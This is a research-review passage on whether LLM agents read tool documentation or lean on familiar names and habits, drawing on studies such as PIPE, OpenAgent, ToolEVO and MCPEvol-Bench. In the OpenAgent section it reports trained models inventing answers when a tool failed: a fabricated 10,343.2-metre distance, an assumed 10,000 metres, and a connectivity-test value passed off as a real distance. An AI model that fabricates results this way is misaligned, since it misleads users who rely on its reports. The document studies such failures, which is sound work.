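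Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSense*, studied models that have no documentation to read at test time. Developers give every tool in a catalogue its own token, which works like an extra word in the model's vocabulary. In training, the model first learns to produce a tool's token from the tool's description, then from a user's request. At test time it sees only a request, and software restricts its output to valid tokens.

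Hathidara and colleagues trained eight versions of Gemma3-4B in this way on the 46,980 entries of ToolBench's catalogue. They counted a success whenever a correct tool was among the 50 best candidates. The versions succeeded 90–96% of the time on ToolBench's standard single-tool requests, which are long and spell out every detail, but only 27–44% of the time on 500 shorter requests written to resemble those of real users. A conventional search program, which compared each request with the tools' written descriptions, did better on the short requests (55.6%) than on the long ones (47.0%), so the short requests were not simply harder.

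The researchers also tested the models on factual questions about the tools. One version, which had found the right tool for 95.7% of the standard requests, correctly answered only 31.4% of four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, and 50% of yes-or-no questions. Its score on the four-option questions had been 55.4% before the second stage of training. That stage, which taught it to match requests to tools, had evidently erased much of the information about the tools that it had learned earlier.

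Three of the four versions of another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, forgot less. They still answered 62–74% of the four-option questions correctly, but found the right tool for only 50–57% of the short requests. A model can thus answer questions about a tool correctly and still fail to connect the tool with an unusual request.

Hathidara and colleagues then repeated the second stage for one Gemma version, using short requests instead of long ones. The model's success on the short test requests rose from 43.8% to 87.8%, while its score on the factual questions fell from 31.4% to 26.0%. The short requests tested transfer only while the model had not trained on similar ones. After that training, it could score high on them despite having learned almost nothing about the tools.

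All of these tools were in the training data, and only the style of the requests was new. The results therefore show that a high score with familiar tools and phrasing reveals little about a model's knowledge, but they don't show that an agent would misread documentation in its prompt.

### New tools that agents neglect

An agent may be able to use a new tool but rarely choose it. Testing an agent with only the relevant tools, as Qin and colleagues did, cannot detect this.

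In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) added three tools for working with images to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of five tools. They counted its tool calls on 100 tasks that required searching for visual information. For comparison, they also ran two general-purpose models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Qwen3 is a close match for Tongyi because the two have the same size and architecture. The table gives the average number of calls per task.

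| Tool | Tongyi | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (old) | 24.18 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| Web browsing (old) | 9.62 | 4.42 | 2.72 |
| Other three old tools together | 0.98 | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| Image description (new) | 1.84 | 1.88 | 2.37 |
| Locating objects in an image (new) | 0.37 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| Cropping an image and searching with it (new) | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.02 |

About 8% of Tongyi's calls went to the new tools, compared with 26% of Gemini's and 38% of Qwen3's. Liu and colleagues call this behavioural inertia. Tongyi's heavy use of web search explains part of the gap, but it also made fewer calls to two of the three new tools in absolute terms. It used the third, which describes images, about as often as Gemini did, perhaps because a text-only model can't begin a visual task without a description.

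To find out whether the agent could have done better, Liu and colleagues took 100 of its failed visual searches and had a stronger model rewrite one decision in each before the agent continued. The agent succeeded in 23% of cases when Gemini-2.5-Pro rewrote the decision and 17% when GPT-5 did, compared with 11% when it resumed from its own decision. Some failures therefore came from one poor decision rather than an inability to finish the task. But rewriting decisions also raised success on text searches, from 4% to 9% with Gemini, and those tasks did not depend on the image tools. The stronger model's better general reasoning probably accounts for some of the improvement.

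An agent can also neglect a new tool because the retriever never offered it as a candidate. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated organisations that pool past requests about their tools to help a retriever find the right one. A new tool has only a description, which resembles a user's next request less closely than stored requests do. With one general-purpose retriever, adding the stored requests cut the share of held-out requests for which the system chose a correct tool from 53.4% to 27.8%, while the share for the remaining requests hardly changed. Retrievers trained to find tools lost much less. When an agent fails to use a new tool, a tester should therefore first check whether the tool was among the candidates the agent saw.

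### What a correct call to a new tool shows

Suppose an agent has trained on issue_refund, which takes amounts in cents, and a tester gives it another shop's tool, reimburse_purchase(purchase_id, value). The agent hasn't seen this name or these arguments before, so a correctly formed call shows that it took them from the definition. If the new tool also takes cents, the call shows little about whether the agent read the unit, because it would enter the same number out of habit.

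If a model could pass out of habit, a pass should barely raise the tester's confidence, as in the Bayesian example. A new tool that counts in dollars would be a much stronger test. A held-out tool tests a new norm only if its rule differs from those of the tools the model has already seen.

Testers can't rely on a similarity score for documentation to make that choice. Two refund tools whose descriptions differ only in the words "cents" and "dollars" would have almost identical embeddings, so Gao and colleagues' method would put the second in the familiar group. Yet the second tool would test the norm about units more strictly than a hotel-booking tool that has unfamiliar documentation but still charges in cents.

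When a model's training data is secret, testers can be most confident that a tool is new to the model if it was released after training ended. Hsieh and colleagues tried this informally in 2023 with recent image-processing tools. Asked to replace a bench in a picture with a blue sofa, GPT-3.5 used only the tools' documentation to combine one that finds objects with one that outlines them. The researchers presented this as an example and did not measure a success rate. A late release date also can't rule out that the model is imitating how older tools are used, since developers reuse each other's conventions.

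Current frontier agents may do much better than the models in these experiments. Gao et al. and Liu et al. trained models with at most 30 billion parameters, and their stronger comparison systems, such as GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, are well behind the best of late 2026. To test whether a current agent follows a norm on new tools, researchers could pair recent tools that keep a common convention with equally simple ones whose documentation departs from it. If the agent succeeded on the first kind and failed on the second by applying the usual convention, general difficulty with new tools would not explain the failures.

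## Experiments that rename tools and keep their function

When an agent fails with a new tool, the cause is hard to find because the tool differs from familiar ones in many ways. Renaming a familiar tool changes much less. If issue_refund becomes tool_17 and nothing else changes, an agent that chooses tools by their descriptions should still call it correctly. Researchers have run this invariance test with many kinds of names, from misspellings to the anonymous identifiers in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), and the kind of name greatly affects the result.

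### Misspelt, scrambled and swapped names

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 105 requests and compared them with people. It applied five levels of noise to the names of tools or their parameters. The table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people chose the right tool.

| Level | What changes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
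| Clean | Nothing | 75.24 | 80.00 | 88.57 |
| Slight | Some names gain, lose or swap up to a third of their characters | 59.05 | 77.14 | 88.57 |
| Medium | Some names run backwards or become random strings | 69.52 | 84.29 | 88.57 |
| Heavy | Tools or parameters trade names, or a tool gains a required parameter | 56.19 | 60.00 | 85.71 |
| Union | One change to tool names and one to parameters, combined | 53.33 | 58.10 | 85.71 |

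People lost less than three points at any level, so the descriptions contained enough information to find the right tool. GPT-4 coped well with random and reversed names but lost 20 points at the Heavy level. Unlike a random string, a name taken from another tool points to the wrong choice, and GPT-4 evidently relied on such names too much. GPT-3.5 lost more to slight misspellings than to random strings. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct errors: they fix the misspelt name and then call a tool that doesn't exist.

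The Heavy level adds a required parameter, which changes the correct call, so it is not a pure invariance test. The models tested are also long out of date. But the difference between uninformative and misleading names also matters for later experiments.

### What training on recorded runs adds

We can't tell from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results where a dependence on names comes from, because OpenAI has not disclosed the models' training data. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined one possible source, training on recorded runs. It applied its test, PIPE, to 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from another, AgentGym. The environments include online shops, databases, games, and text simulations of a household and a science laboratory.

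Each environment had two sets of new tool names. One set used synonyms, so in AgentBench's shop "search" became "query" and "click" became "select". The other used meaningless codes such as z1 and z2. The tools kept their descriptions. A program between the agent and the environment replaced the old names in everything the agent read and translated the agent's calls back, so the environment ran as before. The program rejected any call that used an old name.

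If s₀ is an agent's score with the original names, s₁ its score with synonyms and s₂ its score with meaningless names, the effect of renaming is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀.

A negative Δ means that renaming lowered the score. (The paper's formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, but its results follow this one.)

The largest drops occurred in AgentBench's shop. Other researchers had trained AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models, on recorded runs from AgentBench. The GPT models had no known training on those runs.

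| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |

AgentLM-14B scored highest of the six models with the original names but lost nearly all of that score under both kinds of renaming (Δ = −57.4). A developer who compared only the original-name scores would have picked the wrong model for a shop whose interface might change.

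GPT-5-mini's score collapsed under meaningless names but barely changed with synonyms, so the model had not simply memorised "search" and "click". In AgentGym's version of the shop, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 under both kinds of renaming, though its calls contained almost no old names. Renaming can therefore make a task harder for reasons other than habit. One likely reason is that the program replaced words wherever they occurred, including in the instructions, so the descriptions remained but some became hard to read. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, for example, "inventory" became z2, and the agent read that it could "look-up the game z2 by z2".

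For AgentLM, the results with synonyms are the better evidence because all three GPT models handled the same synonyms. But AgentLM and the GPT models differ in much more than training on recorded runs.

AgentGym allows a fairer comparison. Gu and colleagues tested four small open models before and after training each on AgentGym's recorded runs. Renaming lowered the average score across the ten environments and four models by about 2 points before training and 8 points after. Individual results varied widely, as Qwen3-8B's scores show.

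| Environment | Names | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Original | 10.8 | 86.4 | +75.7 |
| | Synonyms | 13.3 | 80.4 | +67.1 |
| | Meaningless | 14.6 | 84.7 | +70.1 |
| Laboratory | Original | 60.1 | 86.2 | +26.1 |
| | Synonyms | 55.3 | 67.1 | +11.8 |
| | Meaningless | 50.8 | 59.5 | +8.7 |
| Household | Original | 46.0 | 51.0 | +5.0 |
| | Synonyms | 47.0 | 36.5 | −10.5 |
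| | Meaningless | 52.0 | 37.5 | −14.5 |

Nearly all of the model's gains from training carried over to the new names in the shop, but less than half did in the laboratory. In the household, training made the model slightly better with the original names and clearly worse with the new ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that training on recorded runs teaches a model something about what the tools do, but also to rely on their names as a shortcut.

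### Calls to names that no longer exist

A lower score alone doesn't show whether an agent relied on a shortcut or the task became harder, but the agent's errors can. In AgentGym's shopping environment, where "press" had replaced "click", one trained agent called "click". The environment responded that the action was invalid and that the agent should use "press", but the agent called "click" again. In the household environment, another agent kept writing "go to" after similar corrections. Both agents repeated the call that used to be correct, like the refund agent that still enters 2500 after the unit has changed.

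Gu and colleagues counted calls to the old tool names throughout AgentGym. In the laboratory environment with meaningless names, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.00 of these calls per task before training and 6.70 after. Gemma3-4B went from 0.01 to 14.27. An agent stuck in a loop can inflate these averages by repeating one mistake, but the habit almost certainly came from training, since both models made almost no such calls before it.

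Models can also bring habits from earlier training. In AgentGym's database task, the renamed item was the label "sql", which programmers commonly use to mark a block of database code. GPT-3.5 had no known training on AgentGym's runs, but when a meaningless label replaced "sql", it still wrote "sql" about once per task, and its score fell from 13.5 to 5.5. In this experiment, "untrained" means only that a model was not trained on the recorded runs.

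Gu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on names when they have to learn many actions from few examples. This fits the laboratory, with 26 actions, and the shop, with 2 actions and 3,930 training runs. It fits the weather environment poorly, because the trained models almost never called an old name there despite having 19 tools and only 311 training runs. Perhaps the form of the names matters too. An agent may have to copy a name like get_historical_rain from the list it is given, while it can produce ordinary phrases like "go to" and "open" without consulting the list.

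The dependence on names can also rise and fall during training. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench's runs for eight passes, its score on a database task at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones. Later passes narrowed this gap, but in the laboratory the gap persisted to the end, so more training of the same kind does not reliably remove the dependence.

### Interface Reliance

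PIPE forces an agent to give up the old names, but Gu and colleagues also measured whether an agent prefers the old names when it is free to choose. They listed two working names for each action in the prompt, the original and a synonym, and counted how often the agent used each. Since an agent may favour whichever name comes first, they ran every task once in each order.

Suppose that in task k the agent uses the original names n_ori times and the synonyms n_syn times. Its preference in that task is the ratio

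r_k = (n_ori + α) / (n_syn + α),

where α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. Interface Reliance (IR) is the geometric mean of the ratios over all K tasks:

IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log r_k].

An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means a preference for the names used in training.

Suppose an agent trained on issue_refund can now also call the same function as repay_order. It handles two customer orders, each with three items to refund. When issue_refund comes first in the prompt, the agent uses that name for all six refunds, and the ratio for each customer order is (3 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 4. When repay_order comes first, the agent uses issue_refund for the first customer order, which gives 4 again, and repay_order for the second, which gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/4. The agent's IR is the geometric mean of 4, 4, 4 and 1/4, which is 2. Gu and colleagues describe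 two ways of combining results from the two prompt orderings, averaging the counts or averaging the logarithms, and both give 2 here.

An ordinary average of the four ratios would be about 3.1, because 4 is much further from 1 than 1/4 is. Longer tasks make this distortion worse. In one game, GPT-3.5 often used the original name 20 times in one task and the synonym once in another, which gives ratios of 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75 and depends almost entirely on the longer task, while their geometric mean is about 3.2.

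Training raised IR sharply in some environments. In the laboratory, IR rose from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B, consistent with the many calls that used old names there. In the word game Wordle, IR stayed close to 1 for every model. The highest value, 15.5, came from an AgentLM model in AgentBench's household environment, where the paired names were labels that introduce the agent's output, such as ACTION and MOVE. That value therefore reflects a formatting habit more than a choice between tools.

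In AgentBench's shop, the two AgentLM models tested had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, even though renaming had reduced AgentLM's scores there to nearly zero. These models may have been able to use the new names as long as the old ones remained in the prompt. They may instead have made few valid calls of any kind, which would also put the IR near 1, because a task in which the agent uses neither name has a ratio of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. Gu and colleagues counted old-name calls only in AgentGym, so the steepest drops in their study are among the least well explained.

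IR also depends on task length. An agent that always uses the original name has an IR of 2 if each task takes one call and 21 if each takes twenty. Comparing IR in the same environment before and after training is therefore safer than comparing it between environments.

### Names that compete with other information

Names in real software often change along with other things. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 kinds of disturbance, citing a bug report from agent software or a published study for each. They sorted the disturbances by the component of the agent's situation they affect, and tested 21 models on 199 short tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, called the benchmark RobustBench-TC.

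| Component | Kinds | What changes | Typical drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors in the request, or new wording in the request or documentation | Under 5 |
| Action | 6 | A rival tool appears with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 |
| Reward | 6 | Tools advertise their cost or speed, and some names change | About 40 |
| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 |

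Rewording the documentation had little effect, but an agent that never read it would be just as stable. The reward tests give more direct evidence about the effect of names. In some, the rival tool's name ended in "Fast" or "Budget", and models often chose that tool even when its description listed a higher cost. Among these tests, the largest drops came from versions that also abbreviated the correct tool's name.

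These tests altered names and descriptions together, so the 40-point drop is not the effect of renaming alone. But the drop suggests that a model can follow a tool's name over a description that contradicts it, as GPT-4 did with the swapped names in RoTBench.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, scored 71.4% on undisturbed tasks at 8 billion parameters and 77.9% at 32 billion, but in the reward tests the larger model lost 50.9 points and the smaller one 42.9. With only 199 tasks, each of these drops has a margin of error of about 7 points. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 32.6 points. It was the only proprietary model tested, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far stronger, so Zhou and colleagues' results don't show how sensitive the best of them are to names.

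### How mild renaming can flatter a model

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EO-GYM*, found that renaming tools did not lower the accuracy of a model that, like AgentLM, had been trained on recorded runs. Their environment has 35 tools for finding and analysing satellite images. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,642 recorded runs raised the share of questions it answered correctly within three attempts from 49% to 74%. When they renamed all the tools, the trained model scored 75%. They argue that this stability is hard to explain if the model had merely memorised the tools' names.

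However, the renaming changed only the first word of each name. For example, get_object_bbox_by_sar_image became access_object_bbox_by_sar_image, where "bbox" means bounding box and "sar" is a type of radar. The rest of the name still identifies the tool. The result shows that the model did not need the exact string from its training and could copy a slightly different one from the prompt. But a model that looked for "object_bbox" and "sar" and ignored the description would also have passed. Meaningless names like those in PIPE would have ruled this out.

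### Renaming tools to suit the model

If names influence an agent's choice, better names should improve it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tried this with a method called PA-Tool, which replaces a tool's name with one that the model itself tends to produce. The model reads the tool's description and suggests 32 names. For each suggestion s_i, the method counts the others that are spelt similarly:

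φ(s_i) = number of s_j (j ≠ i) with d(s_i, s_j) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ_max.

Here d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ_max is the length of the longest suggestion. The suggestion with the highest count becomes the new name. Lee and colleagues treat a tight cluster of similar suggestions as a sign that such names were common in the model's training data. In support, they found that suggestions clustered more tightly the longer they trained a model on a set of tool definitions.

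With the new names for tools and parameters, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool for 68.6% of requests on the Clean level of RoTBench, up from 58.1%. On another benchmark, MetaTool, a smaller Llama model's score for recognising that no available tool was suitable rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. Gains were smaller on average for larger models, and a few scores fell. Lee and colleagues sorted Llama 3.1 8B's errors on MetaTool and found that calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80%, while other kinds of error fell by about a fifth.

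The tool descriptions did not change, so these small models must have gained by using the names as well. Many of the new names were clearer, so the models were not necessarily matching patterns from training. For example, Figlet, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, became ascii_converter. Lee and colleagues asked three people with software experience to compare the names, and these raters found the new name easier to understand in 52% of cases and the old one in 10%.

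Other comparisons also suggest that much of the improvement came from clearer names. On MetaTool's task of choosing between similar tools, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% with the original names, 70.4% with its own preferred names and 69.3% with names written by people. Names preferred by Qwen2.5-7B helped Llama 3.1 8B almost as much as its own. But the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 65.7% with its own preferred names and only 58.6% with names written by people, so familiarity may matter more for weaker models.

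PA-Tool gives testers a reason to check how clear the original tool names are before interpreting the effect of renaming. If the original names are obscure, synonyms may make the task easier and hide a dependence on the old names. Replacing unusually clear names with meaningless ones removes useful information, and a lower score may reflect that loss.

### What stability under renaming rules out

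How much a pass proves depends on what information the new name still gives the agent. If only one word changes, as in EO-Gym, a pass shows only that the agent doesn't need the exact original string. If the new names are synonyms, the agent may still be choosing by the meaning of the name. If every tool has a meaningless name and the agent still picks the right one, it must have used the description, the arguments or the results of earlier calls. Swapping the tools' names is a stricter test but a less fair one, because the agent has to trust the description over a name that contradicts it.

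A failure is informative mainly when the agent keeps using the old name, especially after an error message has given it the new one. Even then, the agent may understand a good deal. Qwen3-8B did better in the laboratory after training than before with every set of names, even though it called actions that no longer existed.

Renaming can also test norms about the order of calls. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes tests that rename tools and arguments, using names such as enumerate_patients, but keep the underlying functions the same. The ordering rules use the new names too, so a sequence that complied before still complies. An agent that passes does not depend on familiar names to follow the sequence, though it may still be repeating an order it learned in training.

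The same gap exists for every norm that renaming leaves unchanged. A refund agent could find tool_17 by reading its description but still enter the amount in cents out of habit, and renaming the tool would not reveal this.

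## Experiments that keep a tool's name and change its documented behaviour

Renaming a refund tool doesn't change the correct amount, so an agent can still get the amount right out of habit. Changing the documented unit from cents to dollars is a more informative test, because habit and documentation then lead to different amounts and the agent's call shows which one it followed.

The test works only if the agent already has the habit. When a developer keeps its training data secret, testers must guess which conventions the model learned. Researchers who train a model themselves know which conventions were in its training data and can change those specifically.

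### One model trained in two ways

In a study called OpenAgent, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept tools' names and changed their documented behaviour. They trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by SFT and another by RL to answer questions about places in Beijing. The models had 12 tools. One gave the coordinates of a named place, another gave the phone number at given coordinates, and a third gave the name that went with a phone number. Others calculated distances or ticket prices. The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions took from one to six steps. The researchers replaced real names and phone numbers with random strings and used separate databases for training and testing, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

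They then altered the tools in ways neither model had seen in training. The table gives the percentage of all 880 test questions that each model answered correctly. The figures for synonyms, random identifiers and forbidden tools are averages over three tools, which the researchers altered one at a time.

| Tools in the test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
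| Synonym replaces the name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random identifier replaces the name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name stays, but its description rules out the old use | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Multiplier for adult tickets changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Multiplier for child tickets changes from 0.2 to 0.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 |
| Order of prerequisites is reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

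### A familiar name that no longer fits

In the forbidden-tool test, calculate_distance_by_coords kept its name, but its new description limited it to returning a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai as a connection check. A new tool, calculate_separation_via_positions, took over its original function. The synonym test is a good control because it used the same new name but removed the old tool. The SFT model lost about 4 points in the synonym test and 32 in the forbidden-tool test, while the RL model lost 1 and 23. Both models could therefore use the new tool, but they often called the old one instead because its name was familiar.

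In the distance test, 22% of the SFT model's calls went to the forbidden tool, compared with 6% of the RL model's. The SFT model's score fell by 31 points in that test. Distance questions make up about 28% of the whole dataset, so the drop was about as large as if the model had failed every one of them. An average over all questions therefore understates how badly the model did on those that needed the changed tool.

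One error that Lv and colleagues report shows that a model can take in a new description and still not act on it properly. The model wrote that it would use the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai "for API connectivity testing", called the old tool, and gave the result, 300, as the distance between two unrelated places.

### A changed multiplier

The multiplier test is the closest to the refund tool's change of unit. The price tools return a discounted price, so a model asked for the original price has to divide by the documented multiplier. The RL model performed as well with the new multipliers as with the old ones. The SFT model's score fell by 13 points on the adult tool and 6 on the child tool.

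In one case, the tool returned an adult price of 18.8 and the multiplier was now 0.1, so the original price was 188. The SFT model stated the new multiplier correctly, then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94. Dividing by 0.2, the old multiplier for children, gives exactly 94, so the model may have reused a number from training, though not the one that went with this tool. Lv and colleagues attribute the mistake to the old adult multiplier of 0.5, but that would have given 37.6.

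The RL result is surprising because the multipliers never changed in training, so a model that had memorised them would have earned just as much reward. Lv and colleagues argue that RL penalises mistakes and so forces a model to examine descriptions. That explains why the model would learn to use the tools correctly, but not why it would read a multiplier that was always the same.

Another possibility is that RL left more of the original model's reading ability intact. The untrained model's score hardly moved when the multipliers changed. The SFT run's learning rate, which scales each update to the model, was also 30 times higher than the RL run's, so SFT may have overwritten more of that ability. Since the two runs differed in several ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

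### A reversed order

Both trained models failed badly when the order of prerequisites changed. In training, a model that had a place's name had to look up its coordinates before it could get its phone number. In the test, the name led directly to the phone number, which the model then needed to get the coordinates. Lv and colleagues found that both models frequently acted as if the old order still held, even though the documentation described the new one.

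After 40 training steps, the RL model already scored 37.4% with reversed tools and 54.0% with unchanged ones. By step 280, it had gained another 37 points with unchanged tools but only 6 with reversed ones. With reversed tools, the SFT model scored between 13% and 17% at its first three checkpoints, below the untrained model's 20.2%, then jumped to 39.7% at the last. The paper doesn't explain the jump.

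This test also introduced new tool names, so it didn't isolate the order of calls. The new names probably caused little of the loss, because both models handled synonyms well. The reversal also makes some questions longer and others shorter, which may explain part of the untrained model's loss of 9 points. But both trained models kept only 48% of their original scores, compared with 69% for the untrained model.

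This combination is worrying for tool-use norms because an agent trained like the RL model might notice that a refund tool now uses dollars, but still run its checks in the old order after the shop changes the procedure.

### Tasks that no tool could complete

Lv and colleagues also disabled a tool that a question required and offered no alternative, so the right response was to report that the task couldn't be done. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases and the fully trained SFT model in 0.2%. The RL model also did so rarely. When the distance tool returned only an error, the SFT model presented 10,343.2 metres as a calculated distance. In one case, the RL model instead reported that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer.

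Every training question had an answer, so neither model had been trained on a case that called for declining. Adding unsolvable examples to the SFT data, as part of a remedy called PAFT, made refusals nearly universal. The failure therefore came from what the training covered, not from a 7-billion-parameter model being unable to recognise an unsolvable question.

### What the untrained model's losses mean

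Even the untrained model lost about a quarter of its score when random identifiers replaced tool names, a slightly larger proportion than the SFT model lost. The SFT model's larger loss in points is therefore weak evidence that SFT created a new dependence on names. The forbidden-tool test gives better evidence, since the SFT model lost 39% of its score and the untrained model lost 29%. Training still helped overall, as both fully trained models scored higher than the untrained one in every row of the table.

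To check whether the results depended on simulated tools, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, and retrained both models on real responses. The RL model again held up better than the SFT model under renaming, and both again rarely declined impossible tasks. The check replaced only one tool and left out the forbidden-tool, multiplier and reversed-order tests, so the findings about changed meanings still come only from the simulation.

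A single 7-billion-parameter model can show that training on fixed tools can create habits that override a tool's description, but not how strong those habits are in a much larger model with broader training. Larger models don't necessarily do better. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested whether models could continue Python programs correctly after a line in the prompt had redefined familiar identifiers. Every model failed, and in some families the larger models did worse. Those models are long out of date, so the result is a reason to test larger models rather than a prediction about them.

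### Changes announced in error messages

An agent may learn about a change only when a call fails. In another test, Lv and colleagues made a tool return an error that named its replacement. The RL model still answered 89–90% of questions correctly, depending on the tool, while the SFT model fell to 49–65%.

In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 alter the names, parameters and response formats of a set of tools, but left the old documentation and examples in the prompt. When a model called an outdated tool, the error message recommended the new one. This differs from a documented change because the text in the prompt was wrong and the model had to trust the error message instead.

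They compared models trained on the old tools with models trained by their own method, ToolEVO. In ToolEVO, a model explores many sequences of calls to changed tools, reflects on its errors, and writes updated descriptions of the tools into its own prompt. It then trains on its successful attempts. The table gives average scores on the easier questions. ToolEVO's models had practised on the first changed set, so only the second set tests transfer to changes they hadn't met.

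| Model | Old tools | First changed set | Second changed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, no added training | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on old tools | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, no added training | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on old tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |

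After training on the old tools, both small models scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on those tools, but far lower once the tools had changed. For Qwen2-7B, the changes removed most or all of the benefit of training. Llama 3 8B did very badly on the changed tools even without that training, so the difficulty of those tools also contributed to its low score.

Chen and colleagues found that changing a tool's parameters did more harm than changing its name. They suggest that a model may overlook a small parameter change when the tool's name stays the same. If so, an agent may be less likely to check the rest of a tool's definition when it recognises the name.

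### Version changes in larger models

Later studies tested much stronger models on tools that change between versions. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared.

In one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote 123 servers containing 1,272 tools over several rounds. It chose among 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, tightening a parameter or editing a description. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's score had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77.

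The rewrites aimed to preserve what the tools did, so most old calls should still have worked. The design therefore doesn't support reading these losses as old habits persisting. Editing a tool's description lowered scores by an estimated 0.81 points. Since such an edit was meant to leave the tool's behaviour unchanged, this drop is closer to a failed invariance test than a failed sensitivity test. The estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues divided each loss equally among all the changes made to a server.

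In one of their examples, an agent did worse because it followed the new text. The task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, the agent searched by city and found them all. The revised description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations. Its score fell to 5 out of 10. In a related case from Zhou and colleagues, a model stopped using the right tool after they paraphrased its description, because the model decided that the tool couldn't filter members by travel.

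Liu and colleagues also compared current servers with real earlier versions, and GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the earlier ones. They take this to confirm that their simulated changes are realistic. But their tasks came from the current servers, so the score may have been lower because the older tools suited those tasks less well. The simulated versions have the same problem, because the researchers kept only tasks that worked with the original tools.

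In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed what agents could do as well as how the tools were described. Their system, ProEvolve, represents a simulated shop as a graph that links its data and tools, so a change to one part carries through to the rest. It produced 50 histories of the shop, each with four versions. The second version added abilities such as paying in instalments, the third added shortcuts, and the fourth removed some tools. The table shows the average share of steps that each model completed.

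| Model | Original | Abilities added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Removing tools hurt every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 made 8.1 calls per task in the first version and 20.6 in the last. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated attempts to use removed tools. However, ProEvolve generated new tasks for each version, so some of the differences between versions may be due to the tasks.

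The researchers also gave agents a record of their own work in earlier versions. Most made fewer calls but completed no more of the task, and often less. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full record but worse with a summary, perhaps because the summary presented old tools as still available. An agent can therefore pick up outdated habits from its own notes, without further training.

### Changed meanings and frontier models

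None of these version studies cleanly tests a frontier model on a tool that keeps its name while its documented meaning changes. Li and colleagues leave changes in tool behaviour to future work. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) says that benchmarks of this type add, rename and retire tools and revise their parameters. A brief literature search found no equivalent of OpenAgent's forbidden-tool and multiplier tests for frontier models, though one may exist.

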